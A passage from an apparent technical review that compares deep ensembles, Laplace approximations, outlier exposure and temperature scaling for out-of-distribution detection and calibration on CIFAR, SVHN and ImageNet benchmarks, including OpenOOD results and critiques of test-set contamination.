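The ensemble leads less consistently in calibration than in accuracy. In *Learnable Uncertainty*, a single network with temperature scaling has a lower ECE than the plain ensemble on SVHN, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. On CIFAR-10, the ECE is 4.5% for the temperature-scaled network, 6.1% for the ensemble and 10.9% for the untuned Laplace approximation. Daxberger and colleagues, however, found that their default Laplace approximation had the lowest ECE of all the methods they compared on MNIST and CIFAR-10, including the ensemble. They tuned the prior variance by marginal likelihood, which may explain much of the difference.

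### Damaged images

On the damaged images of CIFAR-10-C, lower confidence can be valuable in itself, because accuracy falls too.

In *Being a Bit Frequentist*, the ensemble is better calibrated on these images than the MAP network and the plain Laplace approximation. Training with outliers helps a single network narrow the gap when the images are more heavily damaged. The plain last-layer Laplace approximation in *Learnable Uncertainty* also does worse than the ensemble.

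Daxberger and colleagues got a more favourable result for Laplace. Both of their versions were much better calibrated than the MAP network on CIFAR-10-C and on rotated MNIST digits, and competitive with the ensemble. The version with the full empirical Fisher did best, though its calibration on undamaged images was slightly worse. The same version lowered OOD confidence by 20 points with almost no gain in AUROC. Lowering confidence helps on damaged images, where the task is to give a well-calibrated probability, but does little to separate in-distribution images from OOD ones.

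A later replication also found that deep ensembles do better than a single network on damaged images. *Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?* (2026) follows the protocol of *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia and colleagues, 2019), using a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, ensembles of four and the most severe level of damage. Its results for single networks and deep ensembles closely match those of 2019 on both ordinary and damaged test images, despite different networks and shorter training.

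## Does the gain come from the weight distribution or from the outlier images?

Outlier exposure trains on outlier images, while the plain Laplace approximations and ensembles that it usually beats are trained without them. In *Being a Bit Frequentist*, Kristiadi and colleagues suspect that this difference in data, rather than a flaw in averaging over weights, explains why Bayesian networks do worse at OOD detection. One can test this by giving a Laplace approximation outliers too, either to set the width of its Gaussian after training or as extra training data.

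### Tuning one number on outliers

The width depends on the prior variance s², which one can tune so that the predictions are accurate on familiar images and uncertain on outliers. This one number can reorder images even though the trained weights stay as they are, because it matters most in directions that the training images leave undetermined. In the fur-and-ears model, suppose the familiar image has a logit of 3 and the unfamiliar one, with fur but no ears, has a logit of 4:

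| Prior variance | Confidence, familiar image | Confidence, unfamiliar image |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 97% |
| 10 | 95% | 91% |

In *Learnable Uncertainty*, Kristiadi and colleagues tuned s² for a last-layer Laplace approximation with downscaled ImageNet as the outliers. The table gives FPR95 before and after tuning, next to a network that trained on the same outliers ("OE", which also has a last-layer Laplace approximation on top):

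| OOD images | CIFAR-10, untuned | CIFAR-10, tuned | CIFAR-10, OE | CIFAR-100, untuned | CIFAR-100, tuned | CIFAR-100, OE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 38.9% | 19.6% | 22.8% | 73.3% | 72.4% | 75.9% |
| LSUN scenes | 50.9% | 41.9% | 38.3% | 82.4% | 81.7% | 69.7% |
| The other CIFAR set | 59.7% | 51.4% | 58.0% | 82.9% | 82.3% | 82.4% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 39.0% | 19.1% | 30.0% | 70.6% | 69.1% | 63.1% |
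| Uniform noise | 73.9% | 0.1% | 0.0% | 89.1% | 76.9% | 0.0% |
| Smooth noise | 28.9% | 9.9% | 15.4% | 71.6% | 69.9% | 66.6% |
| Average | 48.5% | 23.7% | 27.4% | 78.3% | 75.4% | 59.6% |

On CIFAR-10, tuning halves the average across the six sets and beats full training on the outliers. Uniform noise accounts for about half of the drop, but the average of the other five sets also falls, from 43.5% to 28.4%.

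On CIFAR-100, tuning brings almost no gain. Kristiadi and colleagues don't explain why, but the average confidences suggest a reason. On CIFAR-10, tuning lowers confidence by 28 points on OOD images and 6 points on familiar ones, while on CIFAR-100 the drops are 7 and 5 points. The Gaussian for CIFAR-100 seems to give OOD and familiar images similar variances, so widening it lowers confidence on both by similar amounts and barely changes how the images rank.

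Even on CIFAR-10, where tuning improved detection, it left the model underconfident. The tuned model's average confidence on familiar images is 90.6%, while the network is right 95% of the time. The outliers may also contribute less to the gain than the table suggests, since they are used only to choose s². Eschenhagen and colleagues improved detection on CIFAR-10 without outliers, by choosing the widest prior that kept average confidence on familiar images above 94%.

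### Hidden units that change only the uncertainty

Kristiadi and colleagues let the outliers affect the shape of the Gaussian as well by adding the hidden units mentioned earlier, called LULA units (for "learnable uncertainty under Laplace approximations"). The outgoing weights of these units are zero, so the logits don't change.

The Laplace approximation nevertheless treats those zeros as uncertain. If a unit has activation h on some image, its outgoing weight adds h² times the weight's variance to the logit's variance (ignoring correlations between weights). The weight's variance is 1/(curvature from the training images + 1/s²), and the curvature is large if the unit responds strongly to the training images. If the unit is inactive on all of them, the weight keeps the full variance s². Suppose s² is 1 and an outlier with a logit of 4 activates such a unit at h = 3. The unit adds 9 to the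 logit's variance, which lowers confidence from 98% to 87% if the variance was otherwise close to zero. Confidence stays the same on a familiar image that doesn't activate the unit.

The best unit therefore responds to outliers but not to familiar images. In effect, the units form a small outlier detector that works by changing the variance.

To train their incoming weights, Kristiadi and colleagues minimise the entropy on 2,000 held-out familiar images minus the entropy on the outliers. The curvature changes at every step, so during training they use a cheap diagonal estimate from a single batch, and they switch to the Kronecker form for the final predictions. Ten epochs take about 20 seconds. With uniform noise left out, the average FPR95 is:

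| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Last-layer Laplace, untuned | 43.5% | 76.2% |
| Untuned, with LULA units | 41.2% | 72.0% |
| Prior variance tuned on outliers | 28.4% | 75.1% |
| Tuned, with LULA units | 27.3% | 70.7% |
| Outlier exposure | 32.9% | 71.5% |
| Outlier exposure, with LULA units | 32.0% | 70.2% |

The units help most on CIFAR-100, where tuning s² failed. Much of that gain comes from smooth noise, on which the units lower the untuned model's FPR95 from 71.6% to 57.1%. On LSUN scenes and CIFAR-10 images, they change FPR95 by at most 0.3 points. The units improve a network already trained on outliers by only about a point.

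The units also make the tuned model much less confident on familiar images. With both changes, average confidence on the CIFAR-10 test set is 83.4%, more than ten points below the network's accuracy. A user who wants usable probabilities as well as a ranking of images would have to recalibrate the probabilities.

### Four likelihoods for outliers

These experiments use the outliers only after training. Kristiadi and colleagues also train on them, which is harder to justify in Bayesian terms. Bayes' rule requires a likelihood, the probability of each label given the weights, and an outlier has no label. They try four ways of handling the missing labels.

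The simplest way to train a Bayesian network on outlier images is to add a "none" class. The network gets one more output with its own weights, and every outlier gets the label "none". Nothing else about the Bayesian calculation changes. The network's confidence on an image is its largest probability among the real classes, so if it gives "none" a probability of 99%, its confidence is at most 1%.

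Soft labels instead treat every label as a list of probabilities y. A familiar ship has 1 for "ship" and 0 elsewhere, and an outlier has 1/c for every class. The likelihood is a Dirichlet distribution centred on the network's prediction p, with a fixed precision γ:

log Γ(γ) − Σ_k log Γ(γp_k) + Σ_k (γp_k − 1) log y_k

Here Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to fractions. For an outlier, all the log y_k are equal and the p_k sum to one, so the last sum is a constant. The remaining term, −Σ_k log Γ(γp_k), is highest when all the p_k are equal, as intended. For a familiar image, the formula breaks down because y_k is zero for every wrong class, which makes log y_k minus infinity. Smoothing the labels slightly avoids the infinity, but accuracy on CIFAR-100 with a Laplace approximation still drops from 76.6% to 72.3%.

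Mixed labels keep the Dirichlet likelihood for outliers and use the ordinary one for familiar images, which avoids the problem.

The outlier-exposure likelihood includes each outlier c times, once with each of the c class labels. For example, a photograph of a mountain is labelled as a ship in one copy and as a deer in another. The log-likelihood of these copies is Σ_k log p_k, which is the usual outlier-exposure penalty multiplied by −c. The penalty is therefore a proper log-likelihood up to a constant factor, though Kristiadi and colleagues admit that the contradictory labels are a heuristic.

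Wang and Aitchison (2021) proposed a related Bayesian method at about the same time. According to Kristiadi and colleagues, the method explains the outliers by the way people curate data sets. It adds a class that has no weights of its own and whose probability depends on the other classes' probabilities. Wang and Aitchison tested it on only one kind of Bayesian network.

These are the average FPR95 values for a Laplace approximation with each likelihood, using downscaled ImageNet as the outliers:

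| Method | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | SVHN | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laplace, no outliers | 19.4% | 68.7% | 17.1% | 53.6% | 81.3% |
| None class | 6.6% | 8.3% | 1.5% | 20.1% | 47.4% |
| Soft labels | 2.2% | 4.1% | 1.0% | 38.5% | 60.9% |
| Mixed labels | 5.5% | 14.3% | 1.1% | 21.8% | 52.5% |
| Outlier-exposure likelihood | 5.4% | 17.0% | 1.1% | 23.3% | 53.9% |
| Outlier exposure, single network | 5.4% | 16.2% | 2.1% | 22.8% | 54.0% |

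Every likelihood greatly improves the Laplace approximation, which supports the suspicion that its weakness was a lack of outliers. The none class does best on both CIFAR sets, where it also beats ordinary outlier exposure. This is little evidence that the Gaussian over the weights helps, because the method differs from outlier exposure in both the none class and the weight distribution, and the study doesn't report how a single ordinary network with a none class performs.

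### The same loss with and without a Gaussian

The bottom two rows make a cleaner comparison, because they use the same outliers and the same loss. Adding the scores without outliers gives a two-by-two design:

| Trained on | Outliers in training | MAP network | With Laplace |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | no | 52.4% | 53.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | yes | 22.8% | 23.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | no | 81.0% | 81.3% |
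| CIFAR-100 | yes | 54.0% | 53.9% |

The outliers lower FPR95 by 27 to 30 points. The Gaussian over the weights changes it by about one point at most, usually for the worse. Uniform noise inflates the effect of the outliers, but they still lower FPR95 by 18 points on CIFAR-10 and 9 on CIFAR-100 when uniform noise is excluded, and the Gaussian still has no effect.

This is strong evidence only about the all-layer diagonal Laplace approximation, which is a weak one. But in *Being Bayesian*, last-layer Laplace added just as little to outlier exposure on house numbers.

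The combination can also be expected to add little, because Kristiadi and colleagues compute the curvature over the outliers as well as the familiar images. A familiar image with 99% on its class contributes a weight of p(1 − p) = 0.0099 for that class, while an outlier with 10% on every class contributes 0.09 for each. The outliers therefore constrain the network's weights tightly along their own features, so the variance shrinks on similar images and the Gaussian has little to add there. This is correct Bayesian behaviour, since the model now has data there and has learned to spread its probability evenly.

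### Ensembles and samplers with a none class

A deep ensemble can use outliers in the same way, by giving every member a none class. Kristiadi and colleagues tried this, along with two more elaborate Bayesian methods. Flipout is a form of variational Bayes over all the weights, and CSGHMC samples weights from several parts of the posterior.

| Method | CIFAR-10, plain | CIFAR-10, none class | CIFAR-100, plain | CIFAR-100, none class |
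|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flipout | 65.0% | 40.9% | 85.4% | 56.2% |
| CSGHMC | 60.3% | 25.0% | 81.0% | 43.0% |
| Laplace (all layers, diagonal) | 53.6% | 20.1% | 81.3% | 47.4% |
| Deep ensemble | 32.3% | 17.0% | 73.3% | 44.4% |

Outlier images improve all four methods, by 15 to 38 points. How a method treats the weights still matters when all the methods use outliers, as Flipout's poor result shows. The ensemble beats the Laplace version by three points on each data set, so averaging several networks still seems to help.

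The ensemble improves even without the uniform noise set, with FPR95 falling from 38.8% to 20.4% on CIFAR-10 and from 68.1% to 55.5% on CIFAR-100. But the improvement depends on the test images being unlike those in the task. When the CIFAR-10 ensemble is tested on CIFAR-100, FPR95 only falls from 52.5% to 51.7%, and when the CIFAR-100 ensemble is tested on CIFAR-10, it rises from 76.4% to 78.5%. The none class also lowers the ensemble's accuracy by about one percentage point on each data set.

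POEM (2022), by Ming, Fan and Li, uses the posterior differently, to choose the training outliers. It keeps a Gaussian over the weights of a linear layer that separates task images from outliers, samples one set of weights from it, and trains on the outliers closest to the resulting boundary. In the comparison by Shen and colleagues, POEM did worse than plain outlier exposure, so it is not clear that choosing outliers this way helps.

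### Outliers made of noise

If most of the gain comes from the outlier images, it matters what kind of images they are. Kristiadi and colleagues repeated their experiments using only smooth noise made from the training images as training outliers. A single network with outlier exposure then had an average FPR95 of 31.0% on CIFAR-10 and 60.1% on CIFAR-100, compared with 52.4% and 81.0% for the MAP network.

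Those averages include smooth noise as a test set. The detailed results omit it, but the five listed scores for CIFAR-10 add up to 186.1, and only division by six gives 31.0%. The network therefore gets a sixth of its average, at an FPR95 of about zero, from the kind of image it trained on. Without that set, the figures are 37.2% and 75.1%. Leaving out uniform noise as well gives the averages for real pictures:

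| Method | SVHN | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAP network, no outliers | 21.8% | 47.9% | 75.9% |
| Deep ensemble, no outliers | 11.7% | 40.3% | 71.2% |
| Outlier exposure, smooth noise | 17.1% | 39.9% | 75.7% |
| The same, with Laplace | 15.2% | 40.5% | 75.9% |
| Outlier exposure, ImageNet | 0.1% | 30.7% | 68.2% |

Using smooth noise as the outliers doesn't improve detection for CIFAR-100. For CIFAR-10, nearly all of the gain is on house numbers, where FPR95 falls from 34.5% to 7.3%, lower than with ImageNet outliers (10.0%). Blurry house numbers may look a bit like smooth noise. The gain is three or four points on classrooms and CIFAR-100 images, and detection gets worse on pictures of clothes.

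The results with noise also show that the soft labels are fragile. With the soft-label likelihood, the Laplace version classifies only 18.8% of in-distribution SVHN images correctly, and the accuracy of variational Bayes on CIFAR-100 falls to 1.0%, which is chance level.

### Does the curvature carry the signal?

A Laplace approximation is supposed to detect unfamiliar images because the curvature records which directions in weight space the training data determine. Zhdanov, Dereka and Kolesnikov (2023), in *Identity Curvature Laplace Approximation for Improved Out-of-Distribution Detection*, tested this by throwing the curvature away. They fit a last-layer Laplace approximation, choose the prior variance by marginal likelihood, and then replace the whole Hessian with I/s². A simpler variant never fits the curvature at all. They used ResNet-18 and the OpenOOD test sets, with three training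 runs for each result. The AUROCs are:

| Score | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-10, far | CIFAR-100, near | CIFAR-100, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain confidence | 88.0% | 90.7% | 80.3% | 77.8% |
| Last-layer Laplace, Kronecker | 88.0% | 90.7% | 80.3% | 77.8% |
| Last-layer Laplace, Gauss-Newton | 88.9% | 91.5% | 81.4% | 80.0% |
| Last-layer Laplace, empirical Fisher | 89.5% | 92.1% | 81.7% | 80.2% |
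| Identity curvature | 90.0% | 92.5% | 81.5% | 80.8% |
| Identity curvature, never fitted | 90.6% | 93.2% | 81.4% | 82.5% |

The usually recommended Kronecker version of the Laplace approximation detects out-of-distribution images no better than plain confidence. Dropping the curvature works as well as the best fitted version, or slightly better. On ImageNet-200, plain confidence beats all the Laplace versions on the near out-of-distribution sets.

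With identity curvature, the variance of every logit is s²‖φ‖², where φ is the image's feature vector. Under the probit formula, all the logits of an image are then divided by the same number,

√(1 + (π/8) s²‖φ‖²)

so the method amounts to temperature scaling with a temperature that depends only on the length of the features. Zhdanov and colleagues report 1/s² = 2.76 for CIFAR-10. A feature vector of length 5 then gives a divisor of 2.1, and one of length 10 gives 3.9. Nothing in this formula depends on which features the training images had in common, and yet detection doesn't suffer.

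Zhdanov and colleagues blame the curvature itself. A few of its eigenvalues are enormous and the rest are tiny, which they argue describes the data poorly when the classes are well separated. They tested this on groups of five CIFAR-100 classes. Identity curvature did better when the classes were unrelated, such as flowers and insects. As they replaced these classes with kinds of tree, one at a time, the ordinary Laplace approximation improved relative to identity curvature and eventually did better. So the curvature seems to help when classes resemble each other.

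Training that favours flat minima also shrinks the gap. Sharpness-aware minimisation searches for weights whose neighbours also have a low loss. With it, ordinary last-layer Laplace reached 91.9% on CIFAR-10's near sets, better than identity curvature on a normally trained network, so the training method mattered more here than the form of the Gaussian.

However, the comparison is confounded, because removing the curvature H from the precision H + I/s² also makes the Gaussian wider in every direction. Zhdanov and colleagues' results show that width alone has an effect, with near AUROC on CIFAR-10 falling from 90.3% to 88.8% as s² falls from 1 to 1/7. A fitted Laplace approximation with a wider prior might have done just as well.

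Park, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection*, take curvature in another direction. They keep one fixed network and measure how sharply the loss curves on the test images themselves. The largest eigenvalue of the Hessian is:

| Images | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-distribution | 203 | 317 | 549 |
| Near OOD | 1,228 | 682 | 942 |
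| Far OOD | 3,417 | 2,348 | 1,148 |

Computing this for every image would take too long, so their detector, FOLD, works with the last layer's features. It starts from the second derivative of log Σ_k exp(z_k) with respect to the logits, diag(p) − ppᵀ, which is the same matrix as Λ in the Gauss-Newton approximation. It carries this matrix back through the last layer's weights and uses the trace of the result as the score, after partly normalising the features. Park and colleagues report an average gain of 1.6 points of AUROC over earlier methods. FOLD needs no outlier images, because they tune the normalisation on substitutes made by masking some logits of familiar images.

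Without the normalisation, the trace is

Σ_k p_k‖w_k‖² − ‖Σ_k p_k w_k‖²

where w_k contains the weights for class k. If these vectors have equal lengths and are at right angles to each other, the trace is proportional to 1 − Σ_k p_k², the uncertainty measure that Abe and colleagues used for ensembles. High curvature on an unfamiliar image is thus partly another name for an undecided prediction. FOLD gets its signal from a single setting of the weights, so its success doesn't support a distribution over them.

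### What the Bayesian side can answer

A Bayesian could fairly argue that learning from outliers is compatible with Bayesian inference. Training with a none class adds labelled data and applies Bayes' rule to it, so its success shows that the earlier models had too little data. Kristiadi and colleagues conclude something close to this. However, the argument doesn't show that the distribution over weights contributes to the ranking.

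Calibration is a better argument for the weight distribution. Outlier exposure leaves a network overconfident on familiar images, and a Laplace approximation partly corrects this. On CIFAR-100, average confidence exceeds accuracy by 8.4 points with outlier exposure alone and by 2.7 points when Laplace is added. Bayesian networks trained with outliers are also generally better calibrated on the corrupted images of CIFAR-10-C than networks trained with outlier exposure alone. The none-class method is an exception on CIFAR-10-C, because corrupted photographs look more like outliers and the network assigns more probability to "none" even when it recognises the object.

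However, temperature scaling can also remove much of the overconfidence on familiar images. In *Learnable Uncertainty*, it reduced the average confidence of an ordinary CIFAR-100 network from 85.7% to 76.8%, one percentage point above its accuracy.

The strongest argument for the weight distribution concerns inputs far from any data. Outlier exposure fails on noise with its pixels multiplied by 2,000, and adding last-layer Laplace fixes most of this failure on CIFAR-10. The theorem behind this guarantees that confidence far from the data has a limit below 100%. It holds for any Gaussian over the weights, so it doesn't depend on outliers. But outliers did influence the results, because the prior variance largely determines how far below 100% the limit is, and in *Being Bayesian*, Kristiadi and colleagues tuned that variance on uniform noise and then tested on scaled uniform noise.

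### An experiment that could separate them

A decisive experiment would test a single network, the same network with last-layer Laplace, and an ensemble, each with no outliers, with outliers used to tune one number, and with outliers used in training with a "none" class. The experiments by Kristiadi and colleagues omit four of these nine combinations, of which the two for a single network matter most.

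One useful comparison would be a single network with a temperature tuned on outliers. Tuning s² lowered FPR95 on CIFAR-10 by 15 points without uniform noise, but temperature scaling without any outliers had already lowered it by six points. If a temperature tuned on the same outliers did as well as s², the shape of the Gaussian would be irrelevant to the gain. If s² still did clearly better, the curvature would be adding to the gain beyond the effect of the outliers.

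The other is a single network with a none class, which would show whether the Laplace version's lead over outlier exposure comes from the extra class. Bitterwolf and colleagues found that ordinary networks detect outliers about equally well whether they are trained with an extra class or with the uniform target, so the extra class may or may not explain the lead.

The experiment would also need several training runs per cell, since results vary between single networks by more than the effects in dispute. Its results should be given separately for each OOD set, and the average should exclude noise and any images from the same source as the training outliers.

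## Does the ranking hold on larger benchmarks?

The ranking from the small-image studies holds only in part. In OpenOOD v1.5, which has stricter rules, outlier exposure still beats the MAP network by several points of AUROC on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, but most of that advantage disappears on larger ImageNet photographs. Zhang and colleagues did not test ensembles or Laplace approximations in OpenOOD v1.5, so evidence on those methods has to come from other studies.

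### The rules of OpenOOD v1.5

Zhang and colleagues surveyed more than 100 recent papers and found no consistent choice of test sets. Some methods had been trained or tuned on the OOD images used to test them. The v1.5 protocol addresses both problems. For CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-200, every method uses a ResNet-18 and three separate training runs, with a standard schedule of 100 epochs. For the full 1,000-class ImageNet, most methods use a downloaded ResNet-50 and a single run.

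Methods with adjustable settings must tune them on validation images. For CIFAR, these are 1,000 held-out test images and 1,000 Tiny ImageNet images from 20 classes that are absent from the OOD test images. For ImageNet, the OOD validation images are 1,763 images from OpenImage-O. Training outliers must also come from different classes than the test images. Under these rules the classes don't overlap, but Tiny ImageNet and OpenImage-O also supply test images.

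These are the AUROCs for the MAP network, with and without temperature scaling, and for outlier exposure:

| Method | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-10, far | CIFAR-100, near | CIFAR-100, far | ImageNet-200, near | ImageNet-200, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAP network | 88.0% | 90.7% | 80.3% | 77.8% | 83.3% | 90.1% |
| With temperature scaling | 88.1% | 91.0% | 80.9% | 78.7% | 83.7% | 90.8% |
| Outlier exposure | 94.8% | 96.0% | 88.3% | 81.4% | 84.8% | 89.0% |

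On ImageNet-200, outlier exposure gains 1.5 points on the near sets and loses 1.1 on the far sets. Both differences are well above the variation between runs. RegMixup, which adds blends of two familiar images to its training data and needs no outliers, reaches 84.1% on the near sets and 90.8% on the far sets. It classifies 87.3% of familiar images correctly, against 85.8% for outlier exposure.

The benchmark omits the deep ensemble and both forms of Laplace approximation, which are three of the five approaches. The accompanying leaderboard, OpenOOD's *A standardized benchmark for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2023), has six boards and accepts new submissions. Two of the boards also count corrupted and restyled images of known classes as in-distribution. In Zhang and colleagues' results, no method is best on every data set. The best near-out-of-distribution score on the full ImageNet was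 82.2%, from a network trained with heavy image augmentation and a detection method that discards most of the network's late activations. Plain confidence with ordinary training scored 76.0%.

### Where the near-set gain comes from

In the earlier CIFAR studies, outlier exposure barely helped a CIFAR-10 classifier recognise CIFAR-100 images as out-of-distribution. Under OpenOOD's rules, it gains 6.8 points on the near-OOD sets, and the choice of outliers probably explains the difference.

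The 597 ImageNet classes that supply the CIFAR outliers don't appear in the tests, but the Tiny ImageNet test images also come from ImageNet.

The averages are consistent with a large gain on Tiny ImageNet and almost none on the other CIFAR dataset. For the CIFAR-10 classifier, 94.8% is the average of 99.5% and 90.1%, and outlier exposure scored 90.1% against CIFAR-100 in both studies by Kristiadi and colleagues. Zhang and colleagues attribute the CIFAR-100 classifier's gain on the near datasets to the resemblance between the outliers and Tiny ImageNet.

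However, outliers that resemble the test images don't guarantee a large gain. For ImageNet-200, the outliers are the other 800 ImageNet classes, and SSB-hard, one of the near sets, also comes from ImageNet, yet the near-set gain is only 1.5 points. Because the familiar images come from ImageNet too, the network can't separate them from the outliers by source and has to learn what they show. With CIFAR, it can learn to tell shrunken ImageNet photographs from CIFAR photographs, and that also works on Tiny ImageNet.

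Zhang and colleagues did not train with outliers on the full ImageNet because they found it hard to collect outliers that didn't overlap with the test sets. Shen and colleagues have since done this training with outliers from ImageNet-21K, the larger collection that also supplied SSB-hard. To test such a network fairly on SSB-hard, researchers would first have to remove that set's 980 categories from the outliers.

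#### Outliers that show the trained classes

Outlier exposure performed badly in the first version of OpenOOD, where Yang and colleagues used the entire Tiny ImageNet training set as outliers, including classes that CIFAR also contains. On CIFAR-10, outlier exposure scored 76.4% on the near sets and 75.2% on the far sets, compared with 86.9% and 89.6% for the MAP network. On CIFAR-100, classification accuracy fell from 77.1% to 51.4%.

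Yang and colleagues had to remove 2,502 of the 10,000 images in the Tiny ImageNet test set because they overlapped with CIFAR-100. If the training set has a similar mix, about a quarter of the outliers taught the network to be unsure about its own classes. UDG, a related method that is designed to filter familiar images out of the outliers first, reached 91.9% on CIFAR-10's near sets with the same data. Poor tuning may also have contributed, since Yang and colleagues did not adapt the other methods to this kind of outlier.

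The test classes also overlapped with the outliers, which should have made Tiny ImageNet easier to detect, but outlier exposure still did badly.

### Adding ensembles and Laplace approximations

Yang and colleagues also tested a deep ensemble, with a single run per method and with Fashion-MNIST in place of SVHN among the far sets. Zhdanov and colleagues later tested last-layer Laplace on the v1.5 sets. Their baselines differ slightly, so the most useful comparison is each method's gain in AUROC over the MAP network in the same study:

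| Method | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-10, far | CIFAR-100, near | CIFAR-100, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outlier exposure, v1.5 outliers | +6.8 | +5.3 | +8.0 | +3.6 |
| Deep ensemble | +3.7 | +3.6 | +2.6 | +3.1 |
| Last-layer Laplace, empirical Fisher | +1.5 | +1.4 | +1.4 | +2.4 |
| Last-layer Laplace, Kronecker | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

This is the same order as in the small-image studies. Outlier exposure's lead over the ensemble on CIFAR-100's far sets is too small to mean much, because the score for outlier exposure there varies by about 1.5 points between runs. In Yang and colleagues' experiment, temperature scaling raised the score on those sets by 3.8 points, more than the ensemble did.

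The ensemble also improves detection when familiar and OOD images come from the same data set, so differences between data sets can't help tell them apart. Yang and colleagues trained networks on some of a data set's classes and tested them on the rest. The ensemble raised AUROC from 81.0% to 83.1% with 50 of CIFAR-100's classes as familiar, and from 73.0% to 76.0% with 20 of Tiny ImageNet's 200 classes.

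On larger photographs, the ensemble may well overtake outlier exposure. Xia and Bouganis's ensemble scored 2.2 points higher than a single network's confidence on 200 ImageNet classes. In Zhdanov and colleagues' experiment, last-layer Laplace did worse than plain confidence on ImageNet-200's near out-of-distribution sets. These studies used different test sets and networks, so the order of the methods at this scale is only a reasonable guess.

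*Epistemic Deep Learning* (2025) includes a plain network, an ensemble of five and a Laplace-bridge classifier in its ImageNet experiments, with ImageNet-O as the OOD set. That choice biases the comparison, because the ImageNet-O images were chosen to fool a ResNet-50, and the paper builds its own networks on ResNet-50.

### Near sets that contain familiar objects

A stricter split between near and far also needs test images that really are OOD. *Mining the Shadows* (2026) lists plain confidence's AUROC on each of the ImageNet-200 test sets:

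| OOD images | Group | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| SSB-hard | near | 80.4% |
| NINCO | near | 86.3% |
| Textures | far | 88.4% |
| OpenImage-O | far | 89.2% |
| iNaturalist | far | 92.8% |

NINCO is closer in difficulty to Textures than to SSB-hard. This may be partly because people checked every NINCO image for objects from ImageNet's 1,000 classes (*Mitigating Simplicity Bias in OOD Detection through Object Co-occurrence Analysis*, 2026), while SSB-hard takes its categories from the ImageNet collection as they are.

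*In or Out?*, the NINCO paper, also cleaned samples of older test sets. It drew 400 images from each and removed every image containing an object from one of the 1,000 classes. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (2026) compares the best detector's FPR95 on the full sets and on the cleaned samples:

| OOD images | Images left of 400 | Best FPR95, full set | Best FPR95, cleaned sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-O | 309 | 18.0% | 12.3% |
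| SSB-easy | 151 | 30.0% | 7.3% |
| SSB-hard | 208 | 33.1% | 24.0% |

Nearly half of the SSB-hard sample contained a familiar object. If that share holds for the full set, a detector that accepts 95% of those images would have an FPR95 of at least about 46%. The best detector's FPR95 is 33.1%, so it must reject many of them, perhaps because the familiar object is small or in the background. A different detector ranks first after cleaning, but this could be chance, since the standard error with 208 images is about three points. Contamination should be milder for ImageNet-200, where only 200 classes count as familiar.

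*Fi-ImageNet-1k* introduces a test set of 655 OOD images found in ImageNet's own validation set. The best FPR95 on it is 65.0%, compared with 16.9% on NINCO. Much of the success on NINCO may therefore come from its images having a different source from ImageNet's, even though they are clean.

Mukhoti, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Raising the Bar on the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection*, object that "near" has no definition independent of the model being tested. They instead train a generator to produce near images, which look like the training images but make the members of a trained ensemble disagree. Deep ensembles did worse on these images than on the standard sets for MNIST, both CIFAR sets and ImageNet. But models that did well on the generated images also tended to do well on the standard sets, so the harder images lowered the scores without changing the ranking much.

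### Nineteen uncertainty methods on ImageNet

Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh (2024), in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement*, compared last-layer Laplace and deep ensembles on the full ImageNet. They reimplemented nineteen methods and ran eighteen of them at this scale. Outlier exposure was not among them. The methods started from a pre-trained ResNet-50, and those that needed training got 50 more epochs. They tuned each method on validation images and ran it with five random seeds.

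Their OOD images are ordinary ImageNet photographs damaged by noise, blur or similar corruptions, at the second of five levels of severity. The test therefore measures how well a method detects a dog in fog, not a new class. These are the ranks among the eighteen methods:

| Method | Detecting damaged images | Calibration on undamaged images |
|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble | 3rd | 6th |
| Last-layer Laplace | 10th | 1st |
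| Temperature scaling | 12th | 7th |
| Plain network | 15th | 14th |

The ensemble again detects out-of-distribution images better than the Laplace approximation but does less for calibration. The comparison gives both methods an advantage over the plain network, because Mucsányi and colleagues tried fourteen ways of turning a spread of predictions into a score and reported the best for methods that produce such a spread. The best score often did not measure disagreement among the predictions, which agrees with Xia and Bouganis's results.

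The Mahalanobis method, which measures an image's distance from the training classes in feature space, was best at detection. It had been tuned on damage of exactly this severity. Ensembles did better than it one level higher, and at the two highest levels it did worse than the plain network.

#### Two kinds of uncertainty that rise together

The benchmark was designed mainly to test whether methods can separate ambiguity in the image from the model's lack of knowledge. The usual approach splits an ensemble's entropy into two parts, using the average entropy of the members to represent ambiguity and their disagreement to represent lack of knowledge.

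On ImageNet, average entropy and disagreement had a rank correlation of at least 0.78 for all twelve methods that allow the split, including ensembles and Laplace, so images with high average entropy usually had high disagreement too. Some correlation is unavoidable because ambiguous images are also rarer in ImageNet, so the model trains on fewer of them. Using a different decomposition, Mucsányi and colleagues estimate that this accounts for a correlation of at most 0.45. Combining two unrelated methods worked better, with a correlation of only 0.15 between the plain network's uncertainty and the Mahalanobis score.

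Mucsányi and colleagues also repeated their whole benchmark on CIFAR-10 with a WideResNet and compared the method rankings with those on ImageNet. The rank correlation was 0.37 for detecting damaged images, and it was below or close to 0.5 on nine of the thirteen tasks. A method's rank on CIFAR-10 is therefore weak evidence of its rank on ImageNet, at least when the OOD images are damaged.

### Natural changes in the data

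*Beyond Deep Ensembles* (Seligmann, Becker and colleagues, 2023) tested accuracy and calibration on shifts that arise in practice, again without new classes. Its image classification tasks include recognising 182 animal species at new camera locations, classifying land use in satellite images from later years, and identifying which of 1,139 genetic treatments a cell from a new experimental batch received.

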